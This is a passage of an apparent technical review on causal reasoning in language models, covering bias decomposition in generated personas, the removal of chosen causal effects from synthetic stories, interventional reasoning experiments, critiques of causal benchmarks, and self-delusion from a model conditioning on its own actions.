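Plečko tested ten open-weight models, ranging from Gemma 3 4B to Llama 3.3 70B, on the same 8,192 people from each of three 2023 surveys. He compared Black and Hispanic people with White people in the first two surveys, and employed women with employed men in the third. The survey effects, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Outcome | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
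|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly marijuana use | −3.8 ± 1.8 | +0.2 ± 0.7 | +1.8 ± 1.0 |
| Diabetes | +5.7 ± 2.0 | +2.7 ± 1.3 | −5.2 ± 1.3 |
| Income below $50,000 | +10.4 ± 1.9 | +0.3 ± 1.3 | +0.5 ± 2.7 |

The spurious effects in the first two rows have opposite signs because the minority respondents are younger on average, and younger people use marijuana more often but have diabetes less often.

Each model has 27 effects, three for each of its nine generated datasets. Plečko calls an effect amplified if it has the same sign as the survey effect and is larger, dampened if it has the same sign and is smaller, and reversed if the sign differs. Depending on the model, 15–44% of the effects were amplified, 30–59% dampened and 7–44% reversed. Across all ten models, 33% were amplified, 47% dampened and 20% reversed.

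These shares overstate what we know about individual effects, because the classification ignores the confidence intervals. Three of the nine survey effects are indistinguishable from zero. For example, the indirect effect of sex on low income is +0.3 ± 1.3, so a model with an effect of +1.0 counts as amplifying it and a model with −0.1 counts as reversing it, though both are within the survey's margin of error. The classification also has no category for effects that are about right, so even a model that had learned the survey's distribution perfectly would appear to amplify some effects and dampen others because of sampling error.

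Models from the same developer weren't noticeably more alike than expected by chance. Plečko measured the distance between two models by adding up the absolute differences between their 27 effects. The average distance within families was 0.80, compared with 0.76 expected by chance. The closest pair was Llama 3 8B and Ministral 3 8B, at 0.35, or about 1.3 percentage points per effect, while the two Gemma models were 1.22 apart. Based on these six families, an audit of one model is a poor guide to another from the same family.

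### Gemma and marijuana

Gemma 3 27B is Plečko's main example of a reversal. The table follows each effect as the model takes over more of the mechanisms:

| | Survey | Outcome replaced | Mediators replaced too | Everything replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −3.8 ± 1.8 | −1.8 ± 2.7 | +4.3 ± 2.9 | −1.0 ± 8.3 |
| Indirect | +0.2 ± 0.7 | −1.1 ± 1.2 | −0.4 ± 1.8 | +1.0 ± 4.9 |
| Spurious | +1.8 ± 1.0 | about +3.7 | +6.7 ± 3.2 | +5.8 ± 8.9 |

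In the survey, minority respondents use marijuana less often than White respondents with the same sex, age, education and income. When Gemma generates the values for education, income and marijuana use, the direct effect has the opposite sign. The total gap is −1.8 points in the survey and +10.6 points in Gemma's output, and more than half of Gemma's gap is spurious. Plečko concludes that Gemma encodes a stereotype that contradicts the data.

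The direct effect changes by 8.1 points, with a margin of error of roughly 3.4 if we treat the two estimates as independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The positive sign is less certain, because Plečko chose his examples from 270 effects. Even if all 270 were truly zero, we would expect about one estimate to be as far from zero, relative to its margin of error, as +4.3 ± 2.9.

When Gemma also generates the person's race, sex and age, the interval for the direct effect runs from about −9 to +7 points. The evidence for a stereotype therefore applies to prompts that specify these characteristics, and we can't tell from it whether the same direct effect exists when Gemma generates them.

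Replacing the *mediators* changes the *direct* effect by 6.1 points, more than replacing the outcome did. This can happen when the direct effect differs between people. Suppose that in a model's stories minority graduates smoke marijuana 7 points more often than White graduates, while minority non-graduates smoke it 5 points less often than White non-graduates. The direct effect averages these two differences, weighted by the shares of graduates and non-graduates in the White group. If 25% of that group are graduates in a survey, the direct effect is 0.25 × 7 − 0.75 × 5 = −2 points. If the model makes 75% of them graduates but the two differences stay the same, it is 0.75 × 7 − 0.25 × 5 = +4 points.

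### Qwen and diabetes

Qwen 3.5 27B had the highest share of reversals, 44%, while its smaller sibling Qwen 3.5 9B had only 7%. Its results for diabetes were:

| | Survey | Outcome replaced | Everything replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | +5.7 ± 2.0 | +0.2 ± 2.1 | −1.8 ± 1.6 |
| Indirect | +2.7 ± 1.3 | +3.2 ± 1.3 | −6.3 ± 1.5 |
| Spurious | −5.2 ± 1.3 | −1.8 ± 1.3 | −1.6 ± 3.3 |
| Gap | +3.2 | +1.6 | −9.7 |

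Minority respondents in the survey are 3.2 percentage points more likely to have diabetes than White respondents. In the stories Qwen writes entirely by itself, minority characters are 9.7 percentage points less likely to have it than White characters. Most of the change in the direct effect comes from the outcome mechanism. Given a real person's age, sex, education, income, weight and exercise habits, Qwen assigns diabetes almost regardless of race.

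The indirect effect barely changes when Qwen supplies the outcome. It falls to −0.1 ± 1.8 when Qwen also supplies the mediators, and by another 6.2 ± 2.4 points when Qwen supplies the background too. Under the theorem, this last fall is due to the people Qwen invents, who may differ in age and sex from the survey respondents. But the prompt has also changed and no longer gives any facts about the person. If this changes what Qwen writes about education or weight, even for people of the same race, age and sex, that difference will also be counted as an effect of the background.

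### Changing the order of replacement

Plečko always replaces the outcome first, then the mediators, then the background. The steps would add up to the full change in any order, but the size of each step could be very different. In the graduate example, suppose the survey's direct effect is −4 points among both graduates and non-graduates. The full change is then 8 points, from −4 to +4.

| | Outcome replaced first | Mediators replaced first |
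|---|---|---|
| Change from the outcome mechanism | +2 | +8 |
| Change from the mediators | +6 | 0 |

The mediators account for none of the change if they come first, and three quarters of it in the other order. When they come first, the share of graduates rises while the survey's outcome rule still applies. That rule has the same racial difference for everyone, so having more graduates doesn't change the difference. The order could matter for Gemma too. Its reversal to +4.3 is the same in either order, because it compares the survey with one generated dataset, but the claim that 6.1 points of the reversal came from the mediators depends on the order.

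One response is to average over all possible orders, which gives 5 points to the outcome mechanism and 3 to the mediators. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) proposed this for changes in data generally, using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) compares this with using a single order that replaces causes before their effects, the opposite of Plečko's. A single order needs far fewer combinations of mechanisms, but unlike Shapley values it doesn't account for how one replacement can alter the effect of another.

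Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, object that Shapley values include impossible orders in their average when only one causal order is possible. This objection is reasonable when an online shop changes its prices and sales then change, but it is weaker here because replacing a survey with a language model is a comparison rather than a sequence of events. Reporting the range of results across different orders would be more informative than reporting the result for a single order or the average.

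Plečko didn't run other orders because they require learning the real-world mechanisms from limited survey data, which is hard when there are several mediators. For the marijuana survey, though, replacing the mediators first looks feasible. Gemma has already generated education and income for the survey's respondents, and estimating the survey effects already involves fitting how marijuana use depends on race, background, education and income. The main risk is that Gemma's stories contain combinations of these variables that are rare in the survey.

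### Details that the story adds

A story contains details that are not variables in the diagram. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* that biases in the characters models invent can make simulated outcomes deviate significantly from real ones. These details can distort the decomposition when they affect both a mediator and the outcome.

Suppose half the characters a model invents are carefree and half are cautious. Of the carefree characters, 20% have a high income and 40% smoke marijuana. Of the cautious ones, 60% have a high income and 10% smoke. Income has no effect on smoking. A quarter of the high earners are carefree, so 17.5% of high earners smoke. Two thirds of the other characters are carefree, so 30% of them smoke. The formula would count this 12.5-point difference as an effect of income, and any racial difference in income would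 produce a false indirect effect.

One check is to compare Plečko's first two generated datasets, because the prompt states the income in one and the model chooses it in the other. If people with the same recorded characteristics smoke at different rates in the two datasets, the overall difference in smoking rates between them measures more than the effect of changing the mediators.

Even if the rates agree, the model may be treating a person with a high income as cautious without stating it, which would again produce a rate of 17.5%. As with the simulated customers, a better test is to generate the person first, then continue the same description once with a high income and once with a low one. In the example, 25% would smoke either way, so income has no effect.

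### Choosing the diagram

People choose which variables to treat as confounders and which as mediators, and that choice can determine the conclusion. In *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) twice analysed the gap between men and women in the Adult dataset, a standard collection of US census records. With education as the confounder and working hours as the mediator, about 16 points of the 19-point gap were a direct effect of sex. With family relationship and native country as confounders, and working hours and occupation as mediators, 97% of a gap of about 17 points was spurious.

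Neither version is very convincing. Sex can affect education, which would make education a mediator. The relationship variable includes the values "husband" and "wife", so it often reveals a person's sex, leaving few men and women with the same value to compare. But both analyses fit the template, and the calculation gives the user no sign that their conclusions conflict.

Okanović and colleagues tested how well language models can suggest a diagram. They gave five models the variable names for twelve cases, each in five different orders, and asked which variables were background and how to order the rest. GPT-6 Astra matched the reference diagram in 85% of its answers, while the four smaller open-weight models matched it in 12–60%. Several of Astra's errors were reasonable alternatives. For example, it always placed employer type before working hours, while the reference had the reverse.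 Either order could be right, depending on whether people choose an employer to suit their hours or accept the hours an employer sets.

That disagreement doesn't change the total direct or indirect effect of sex on salary, because hours and employer type are mediators in both diagrams. It does change the analysis of employer type as an outcome, and it can change the contribution of each mediator. Berarducci and colleagues prove that these separate contributions don't depend on the order if the mediators are independent given X and Z and the model is linear. Hours and employer type are unlikely to meet that condition.

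### Generating stories without the chosen effects

Okanović and colleagues measure disparities and also remove chosen ones from generated text. In their example, an analyst needs fictional applicants to test an employment service. The analyst wants sex to have no direct effect on employment or salary, but accepts differences that come from education.

Their system begins with *population grounding*. It fits a statistical model to survey records and uses that model, instead of the language model's learned distribution, to set how common each combination of attributes should be. It then adjusts the records to remove the effects the user has chosen, draws a set of attributes from the adjusted data and puts them in the prompt as fixed facts. The language model writes a story from these facts. The system checks that the facts appear correctly and prompts the model again if they don't.

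To remove all effects of sex, the adjustment recalculates each woman's attributes in causal order as though she were a man, preserving her rank. A woman at the 60th percentile of education among women of her age moves to the 60th percentile among men of that age. If her salary is at the 70th percentile among women with her original background, education and job, she gets the 70th-percentile salary for men with that background and her adjusted education and job. Analysts could instead choose women as the reference group, which would also equalize pay between the groups, but at the women's level.

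*Business necessity*, a term from US discrimination law, lets the user make exceptions. The user lists variables that can justify a difference, and the system keeps every path from sex to the outcome that passes through at least one of them. If education is on the list, these paths stay:

- sex → education → salary
- sex → education → employment → salary

The path sex → employment → salary and the direct arrow from sex to salary can still be removed. The causal analysis can't show whether education is a fair reason for a salary difference, especially if discrimination affected who got the education.

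### The guarantee and its conditions

When the user removes every effect of sex and allows no exceptions, Okanović and colleagues prove that

P(attributes | sex, age) = P(attributes | man, age) in the original population.

Men and women of the same age therefore have the same distribution of education, employment and salary. The proof assumes that the diagram is right and that the system has the exact population distribution. In practice, the system has to estimate that distribution from survey data, which may not represent the population the user has in mind.

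The guarantee applies at each age, so the user's inputs can bring back an overall gap. Suppose that after the adjustment, 60% of 30-year-olds and 30% of 60-year-olds of either sex have low salaries. If a user asks for women of whom 80% are 30 and 20% are 60, and for men split evenly between the two ages, then 54% of the women and 45% of the men will have low salaries. Sex and age must be independent in the requests to rule out such a gap.

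A similar problem arises when the user supplies a real woman's education and asks the system to fill in her salary. Her education may already reflect the effects the user wants to remove, so either the system would have to replace it with the adjusted value or the user would have to draw it from the adjusted population.

### Matching and removing effects

Okanović and colleagues tested four language models on the same three surveys and on an artificial population with known effects. Before removing anything, they checked whether the stories reproduced the original disparities. The table gives the average error in the gap for the final outcome, in percentage points, when the system generated every attribute:

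| | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Probabilities in the prompt | Attributes drawn in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.25 | 7.62 | 1.74 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3-8B | 4.14 | 8.92 | 12.42 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.06 | 2.19 | 1.83 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 8.45 | 8.99 | 8.96 | 0.66 |

The last two columns use the same fitted survey model. In the first of them, the prompt gives the language model the probabilities and lets it choose the attributes. In the second, a program draws the attributes and the language model only writes them up. Some language models evidently can't sample reliably even when the prompt gives them the right probabilities. The low errors in the last column are little evidence about the language models' own distributions, and they are low partly because the system fits its statistical model to the same records that supply the reference effects.

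Removal also worked well when there were no exceptions. These are the average sizes of the effects before and after, again with the system generating every attribute:

| Removed | Intermediate outcome, before → after | Final outcome, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 5.59 → 0.75 | 6.82 → 1.32 |
| Indirect effect | 3.33 → 1.04 | 2.62 → 0.97 |
| Spurious effect | 0.76 → 0.09 | 2.98 → 0.08 |
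| All three (gap) | 8.65 → 0.64 | 6.56 → 0.54 |

The intermediate outcomes include income and employment, which also affect the final outcome. After the researchers removed all three effects, each was small, so the small gaps don't come from large effects cancelling out. All four language models gave similar results, as we would expect if they were only writing up attributes drawn elsewhere. An annotator recovered the drawn values from the stories 98.7–99.99% of the time. Each experiment used a single random seed, so the confidence intervals don't include variation between runs.

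The results with an exception for education are harder to interpret. In the artificial population, the gap in low salaries fell from 9.27 to 4.15 points when the researchers removed everything except the paths through education, which suggests that these paths contribute about 4 points. Removing only the other indirect path, through employment, should therefore have reduced the indirect effect to roughly that size, but it rose from 6.96 to 7.26 points. Okanović and colleagues consider this consistent with the exception, but note that they can't tell from their totals which effects were permitted and which the system failed to remove. The system may have left most of the effect through employment in place.

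The system also controls only the attributes it draws. One of its sample stories, with all effects on salary removed, is about Martha, who is in her sixties or early seventies, works part-time and earns less than $25,000. Those facts came from the adjusted data. The language model added that she spends her afternoons gardening and works as a library assistant, and the adjustment does not ensure that such details are equally common in stories about men.

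## Asking the model directly what an intervention would do

Back-door adjustment starts with observations and calculates what an intervention would do. With a language model we may be able to skip the calculation, because its training text also includes reports of what happened after people intervened, as in clinical trials, repairs, recipes and price changes. A model that predicts this text well must assign good probabilities to the results of interventions, so perhaps we can ask the model for them.

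### Intervention as a condition in the prompt

Suppose the training text includes records from the hospital where doctors mostly treat severe cases, and reports of a large trial in which researchers randomly assigned the treatment to the same kind of patients. If both sources report outcomes faithfully, a model that has learned them perfectly gives a recovery probability of 0.58 after "the doctor prescribed the treatment" and 0.70 after "we assigned the patient to the treatment". Both are ordinary conditional probabilities, but the second equals P(recovery | do(treatment)). Back-door adjustment also gave 0.70, but reading the probability from the model doesn't require knowing how severe the cases were or drawing a causal diagram.

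This doesn't contradict the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which limits what observations alone can establish. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that language models capture only P(y | x) because they learn from passive, static text. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, had already answered this kind of argument by pointing out that passive data need not be observational. They quote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, where Alice eats a cake to find out whether it will make her grow or shrink, and a reader learns the result of her experiment without doing one.

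Asking the model directly can work only if its training text reports the intervention, or something close enough to generalise from. There are many trials of common drugs, but *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) notes that data from interventions are generally limited and costly.

The reports also have to be reliable. Suppose a treatment has no effect, but half of its small trials happen to show a 5-point gain and the other half a 5-point loss. If journals publish every gain and only one loss in five, the average published effect is +3.3 points, and a model that has learned the literature perfectly will reproduce that figure.

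Finally, the prompt has to select the right reports. "Patients who received the treatment" could describe the hospital's records or the trial. If 80% of the text with this wording comes from records and 20% from trials, the implied effect is 0.8 × (−0.12) + 0.2 × 0.15 = −0.066, which still has the wrong sign. Trials would need more than 44% of the weight to make it positive. Gui and Toubia tried to select the right kind of text with an unblinded prompt, in which they told the model that the survey drew prices at random. One check is to ask the question with both "we saw" and "we assigned". If the model gives the same answer to both for a treatment that doctors clearly reserve for sicker patients, the wording probably isn't selecting between records and trials.

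*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) uses direct questions to choose between causal diagrams that fit the same observations. A separate program asks a language model whether setting one variable changes another, then updates the probability of each diagram. If two diagrams start out equally likely and the answers are right 90% of the time, one answer raises the probability of the diagram it supports to 90%. Asking again adds little if the model would repeat its mistake.

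### A network trained on reports of interventions

Butkus and Kriegeskorte tested what a language model can learn from next-token prediction when the training text meets all these conditions. Their text, written in an artificial language, is about simple structural causal models. Each causal model has four variables in a fixed order, and each variable equals a constant, plus a weighted sum of the earlier variables, plus a little random noise. The ten constants and weights can each be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 causal models. Each has a four-letter name.

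A *data* string names a model, sets at most two of its variables to chosen values, and lists one noisy sample of all four variables. An *inference* string answers a counterfactual question by giving the expected value and remaining uncertainty for each variable. For example, suppose V₂ is V₁ plus noise, and we observe V₁ = 1.0 and V₂ = 1.2. The noise must be 0.2, so if V₁ had been −2.0, V₂ would have been −1.8.

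For 1,000 of the models, the training text included data strings but no inference strings. Butkus and Kriegeskorte then asked the trained network, a 12-layer transformer, counterfactual questions about both groups:

| | Average error, models with inference strings | Average error, the 1,000 held-out models |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the average answer | 2.340 | 2.237 |
| Trained network | 0.017 | 0.016 |

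These errors are small even compared with 0.1, the smallest difference between two numbers in the language. The training text contained no answers about the held-out models, so the network couldn't have copied them. It must have combined what it learned about each of these models from noisy data with a method for calculating counterfactuals that it learned from other models.

The activations support this explanation. Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained linear decoders, which are simple classifiers, to read each weight of the named model from the network's activations. In the seventh layer, the decoders' accuracy ranged from 45% to 100% depending on the weight, while guessing would be right a third of the time. In one example, the researchers edited the activations in the third layer until the decoder read the weight from V₁ to V₂ as 1 instead of 0. The network's predictions changed to the correct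 ones for the model with the new weight. This is stronger evidence than decoding alone, because information can be present in activations without affecting the output.

The conditions were much better than in ordinary text. During training, the network received about 3,000 data strings for every model, all of them accurate, and a special token marked each intervention. There were also no hidden confounders, and the variables always came in causal order, so one could find the weights from observational data alone by regressing each variable on the earlier ones. The experiment therefore couldn't show what a network does when observational data are misleading and no adjustment can correct them.

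### When observations and experiments disagree

In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) built worlds for that case. A hidden variable raises X and lowers Y, while X raises Y. In one of these worlds, the correlation between X and Y is −0.86, even though setting X higher increases Y. The sign reverses as it did in the hospital example, but here the variable corresponding to severity is unrecorded.

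Xun trained small transformers with 25.7 million parameters on a constant supply of new worlds. Each prompt contains a few records from one world and asks for the value of Y when somebody sets X to a given number. Asking this for five values of X gives a line, whose slope should be positive. Three networks, each trained on a different kind of prompt, gave these results in 50 test worlds:

| Records in the prompt | Correct direction | Almost no response | Reversed |
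|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and experiments on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Experiments on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The records are noisy, so even an ideal line-fitting method would get the direction wrong in about 9% of worlds. That is enough to explain the four reversals in the last row. Observations can't reveal the effect when the confounder is hidden, so the first row doesn't really show a failure of reasoning. The mixed prompts are more worrying because they contain the experimental records that answer the question, and the network still reversed the direction in 19 worlds. Doubling the number of experimental records didn't help.

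In Xun's experiment with observation-only prompts, raising the share of interventional training examples from zero to 100% more than doubled the strength of the network's response, but its direction stayed wrong. Every prompt describes a new world, so training can teach the network how strongly variables tend to respond to interventions, but the network has to infer which way Y moves from the observations in the prompt. Following the correlation is also a good strategy during training, because most randomly chosen pairs of variables have no hidden confounder. In Butkus and Kriegeskorte's experiment, by contrast, the same named models came up thousands of times, so the network could store what it learned about each one.

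Xun then took the network trained on mixed prompts and erased the observations from its prompts, without retraining it. It got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds, and its average response rose from −9% to +56% of the true effect. In another test, every prompt had four experimental records. The network was right in 31 of 37 worlds with one observational record added, 22 with two and 17 with four. Replacing the numbers in the observational records with zeros prevented most of this decline, so it was caused by their content and not the longer prompt.

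Xun used activation patching to find where in the network the observations had their effect. Each question was run once with the real observations and once with zeros, and activations from the second run were copied into the first. Copying them at the positions of the observational records restored between 81% and 104% of the response in every layer but the last, where it had no effect. The abstract places the "switch" in the middle layers, but these figures don't set those layers apart. Copying in the earliest layers is almost the same as erasing the records, and copying in the last layer can't matter because no later layer can carry the information to the answer. The more informative result is that the misleading information stayed at the records' own positions until late in the network. Xun also searched for a small group of components responsible for the reversal but didn't find one.

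The score of 41 out of 50 should also be read with caution, because X raised Y in every training and test world, so a network that always gave a positive slope would have scored 50. When Xun tested the experiments-only network on textbook causal diagrams, it gave a positive effect in 24 of the 27 worlds where the true effect was negative. Xun then retrained the networks on worlds with effects in both directions. The experiments-only network learned to identify the effect's direction in worlds like those it was trained on, with an average response of 74% of the true effect, but it still tended to give positive answers on the textbook diagrams. The network retrained on mixed prompts hardly responded to the intervention. Xun concludes that the ability is in the weights and that the context switches it off. This conclusion fits the original mixed-prompt network better than the retrained one,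 which seems never to have learned to use the experiments.

A version with 0.93 billion parameters still reversed the direction of the effect more often with mixed prompts (14 of 44 worlds) than with experiments only (3 of 50). But its responses were weak. Even with experiments only, it was right in 14 worlds and nearly flat in 33. These are toy networks, and a large pretrained model might behave differently. Anyone who includes observational statistics in a prompt about an intervention could easily ask again without them and see whether the answer changes direction.

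### Intervention questions for pretrained models

Pretrained models often do well on questions about interventions, but they can pass some of the tests without reasoning about the intervention. In *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) described small causal diagrams in words and asked models whether one variable would still affect another after an intervention. If A causes B and an intervention fixes B, changing A no longer changes B. GPT-4-turbo was right in 97% of such cases when the variables were named with random letters, but in only 57% when the arrow from A to B represented a well-known causal fact.

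Familiar names can also help. CLadder, a widely used benchmark from 2023, describes a causal diagram and some probabilities in words and asks a yes-or-no question. One example, given in *CRAwDAD* (2025), is whether scores would improve if somebody made students drink coffee before an exam. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced names such as "smoking" with X₁ and X₂ and left everything else the same. For five small models, average accuracy on intervention questions fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, and nine larger open-weight models showed a similar drop. The fall was largest for topics such as vaccines and smoking. Replacing made-up words with symbols made almost no difference, which suggests the models had been using what they already knew about the familiar topics.

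Yu and Zhou also found no drop in accuracy on observational questions and take this as evidence that the symbols didn't simply make every question harder. But the small models' accuracy on those questions started at 50.8%, about the same as guessing, so it could hardly have fallen. The main results also come from models that answered without written reasoning.

Recent reasoning models regularly score above 90% on CLadder. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) shows why these scores might not be good evidence of causal reasoning. In many questions about average effects, the first two numbers are the outcome rates without and with the treatment, and comparing them gives the right answer almost every time. A random forest trained on surface features of the questions reached 87%. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the causal diagram and the background conditions,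 five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted all the probabilities, the models still scored well above 50%.

A capable reader might guess the missing diagram, and comparing the two rates is the correct method when there is no confounding. A score above chance with all the probabilities deleted is harder to explain, though knowledge of vaccines or smoking could account for part of it. Clarke and colleagues suspect that many models have learned patterns from copies of the benchmark in their training data. The leading models they tested got only 49–52% on CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract names, while the random forest got 79%.

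*CausalT5k* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 mistook an association for an effect in 3.7% of 1,360 cases, compared with 17.3% for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The correct answer was "no" in every case, so a model that rejected every causal claim would have scored 100%. The improvement could therefore partly reflect greater scepticism rather than better causal reasoning.

Tests where a model can obtain new data avoid some of these problems. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) placed AI agents in simulated worlds with hidden causal models. The agents could request observations or intervene, and in some versions they could analyse the results with code. On simple questions that named the comparison to make, nine of the 17 models reached at least 96% in their best set-up. On a harder set of questions and decisions, the best score was 94%. Models that guessed without data scored 38–58%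 on a larger set of such tasks, and memory alone can't produce that improvement. The results also depended on the software around the model, with GPT-6 Astra's score on the harder set ranging from 41% to 77%.

Agents did much worse when they had to decide what to test. In another part of the benchmark, they had 15 experiments to repair a failing system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, with about 25 controls. Chen and colleagues assigned the causal roles of the controls at random so that knowledge of real greenhouses would help little. GPT-6 Astra found a working fix and explained it correctly in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Astra found a working fix, with or without a correct explanation, in 53% of cases, barely more than the 51% achieved by a simple program that ranked controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them. In worlds where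 the observed correlation pointed the wrong way, Opus found a working fix 38% of the time and Astra 56%. Agents recommended a working fix 95% of the time once they had tried it, so the difficulty was mostly in finding one.

None of these benchmarks shows how well a model predicts the results of real experiments. Gui and Toubia cite a more relevant comparison across 70 US studies, in which GPT-4's predictions tracked the measured effects but overstated them.

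### Probability judgments in a small causal graph

If rain and a sprinkler can each make a lawn wet, a wet lawn is evidence for both. Learning that the sprinkler was on then makes rain less likely. This is called explaining away, and it depends on the direction of causation, since it happens with two causes of one effect but not with two effects of one cause.

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases*, gave more than 20 language models 11 tasks with this structure and compared their answers with those of 48 students. They summarised each model's answers with a formula for the probability of the effect:

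P(effect | C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂.

C₁ and C₂ are each 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it isn't, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. Suppose both causes have strength 0.8, each is present half the time, and b is 0.1. Given a wet lawn, the probability of rain is 89% if the sprinkler was off and 54% if it was on, a difference of 35 percentage points.

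The difference was only about 10 points for the students but much larger for most models. A related study, *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), found explaining away in 27 of 30 models. When told nothing about the effect, most models also judged the two causes independent, as the description implied, while people often didn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pattern of answers hardly changed when Dettki and colleagues replaced the variable names with random strings or added irrelevant text. Other models were less stable, and written reasoning often helped them.

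Many models can therefore apply a causal diagram consistently when the prompt states it. The tasks have no single correct numerical answers because the prompts don't give the causal strengths or base rates. The students' weaker explaining away may partly reflect a reasonable belief that other causes exist. The questions are also about observations rather than interventions. An intervention question would be how likely it is that it rained, given that somebody wet the lawn with a hose. The wet lawn would then be no evidence of rain.

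### Repeating causal statements or inferring causes

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that language models recite causal knowledge and "cannot be causal". They propose that a model answers a causal question correctly when its training text contained the relevant causal facts, such as that smoking causes cancer. The model then needs only to learn which words go together.

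*Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that a model can learn which changes in wording affect what follows by processing text from an enormous range of contexts, and it compares this to an experimenter varying one circumstance at a time. The comparison is limited because an experimenter chooses which circumstance to vary, while in ordinary text several circumstances tend to change together. For example, expensive packs of Coca-Cola appear in descriptions of expensive shops, and reading more descriptions doesn't separate the effect of the price from the effect of the shop. Learning what makes a difference to the text is enough to learn what makes a difference in the world only if the text includes suitable experiments or the differences that matter aren't confounded.

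Butkus and Kriegeskorte's results rule out the strongest form of the repetition view, that a network trained to predict text can only repeat it. Their network answered questions whose answers it had never received, and editing its internal representation changed those answers as predicted. But the network learned from an artificial language, so the results don't establish that commercial models learned the same thing from the web. Astorga and colleagues provide some evidence of transfer to pretrained models. They trained language models on simulated causal systems with meaningless variable names, and the models improved on medical questions and independent benchmarks. In these tasks the prompt supplied the causal mechanisms, so the models learned to work through a given structure, not to discover one.

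The drop in accuracy without familiar names and the high CLadder scores without the necessary information both favour the repetition view, or at least show that repetition and shortcuts can produce good scores. The agents' use of new data in *ACED* is evidence against that view, because no training text could have contained the answers for those hidden worlds. Xun's networks don't clearly support either view, because some of them could use experimental evidence but did so much less when the prompt also contained misleading observations.

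A model might repeat the result of a famous drug trial and reason about a new diagram in the same conversation, so a whole model may not fit either description. If many good trials have measured a common drug's effect, accurately repeating their results is better than anything the model could infer from observational text. Whether the model repeats or reasons matters more for interventions that nobody has tried or reported, such as a new price in a particular shop. The model then has no result to repeat, and a confident answer may be based on how prices and purchases usually go together.

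## When the cause is text the model itself wrote

In the questions so far, a person chose the cause, such as a price or a treatment, and put it in the prompt. But a language model also writes much of the text it conditions on, because each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next. If that text contains a guess, the model may later treat the guess as information.

### Treating a guess as evidence

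*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion and explains it with a game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of many such games. Each record lists the box the expert opened and its contents, but not what the expert knew.

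Every expert who opened box 1 found the prize, so the model correctly learns that P(prize | box 1) = 1. Now suppose the model plays the game itself by sampling a box from its learned distribution. It picks each box half the time, as the experts did. Once "box 1" is in its context, it assigns probability 1 to a prize, as it would after picking box 2, but the true chance is 1/2.

The location of the prize, θ, is a confounder because it affects both the expert's choice a and the contents o of the opened box. By Bayes' rule,

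p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) p(a | θ) p(o | θ, a),

where ∝ means that we still have to rescale the right-hand side to sum to one. The middle factor describes how the expert chooses. A model that doesn't know θ chooses by some other rule, q(a), which is the same for every location. Replacing p(a | θ) with q(a) therefore multiplies every location by the same number, and the rescaling removes it:

p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) p(o | θ, a).

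Before anyone opens the box there is no outcome, so the last factor drops out of both formulas. If the model picks box 1, the first formula gives the two locations weights of 1/2 × 1 and 1/2 × 0, which puts the prize in box 1 for certain. The second formula gives each location a weight of 1/2, so the chance of a prize is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2. This calculation is back-door adjustment for the location. If box 1 turns out to contain the frog, the first formula gives zero for both locations, because the expert never opens the wrong box.

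In a longer game the error can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. Before the pull, arm 3 had a 20% chance of being the best. After the loss, this falls to 8% if the model treats its pull as an intervention, but rises to 33% if it treats the pull as evidence. It rises because an expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best, which outweighs a loss being a third as likely. After five straight losses on arm 3, the probability is 0.1% if the pulls are treated as interventions and 89% if they are treated as evidence.

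They printed three runs of 20 rounds for each approach. When the model conditioned on its own choices, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs, and in one it pulled the same bad arm 19 times. When it treated its choices as interventions, it tried more arms early and mostly pulled the best one in the last ten rounds of every run.

The two formulas agree if the expert's choice doesn't depend on θ, or once the context or the outcome reveals θ. If the expert opened the right box only 90% of the time, for example, the model would be overconfident before opening a box, but the box's contents would then reveal the prize's location under either formula. The causal order matters too. If somebody hid the prize in whichever box the player had picked, the choice would determine the location, so intervening on the choice would also make the location certain.

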